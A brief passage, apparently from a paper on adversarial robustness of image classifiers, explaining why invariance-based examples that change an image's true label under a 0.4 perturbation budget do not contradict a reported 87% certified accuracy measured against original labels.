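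The invariance-based examples stay within the stated budget and show that an image's original label can become wrong when an attacker may change every pixel by 0.4. They are still consistent with the guarantee of 87% accuracy at 0.4, because that accuracy is measured against the original labels.
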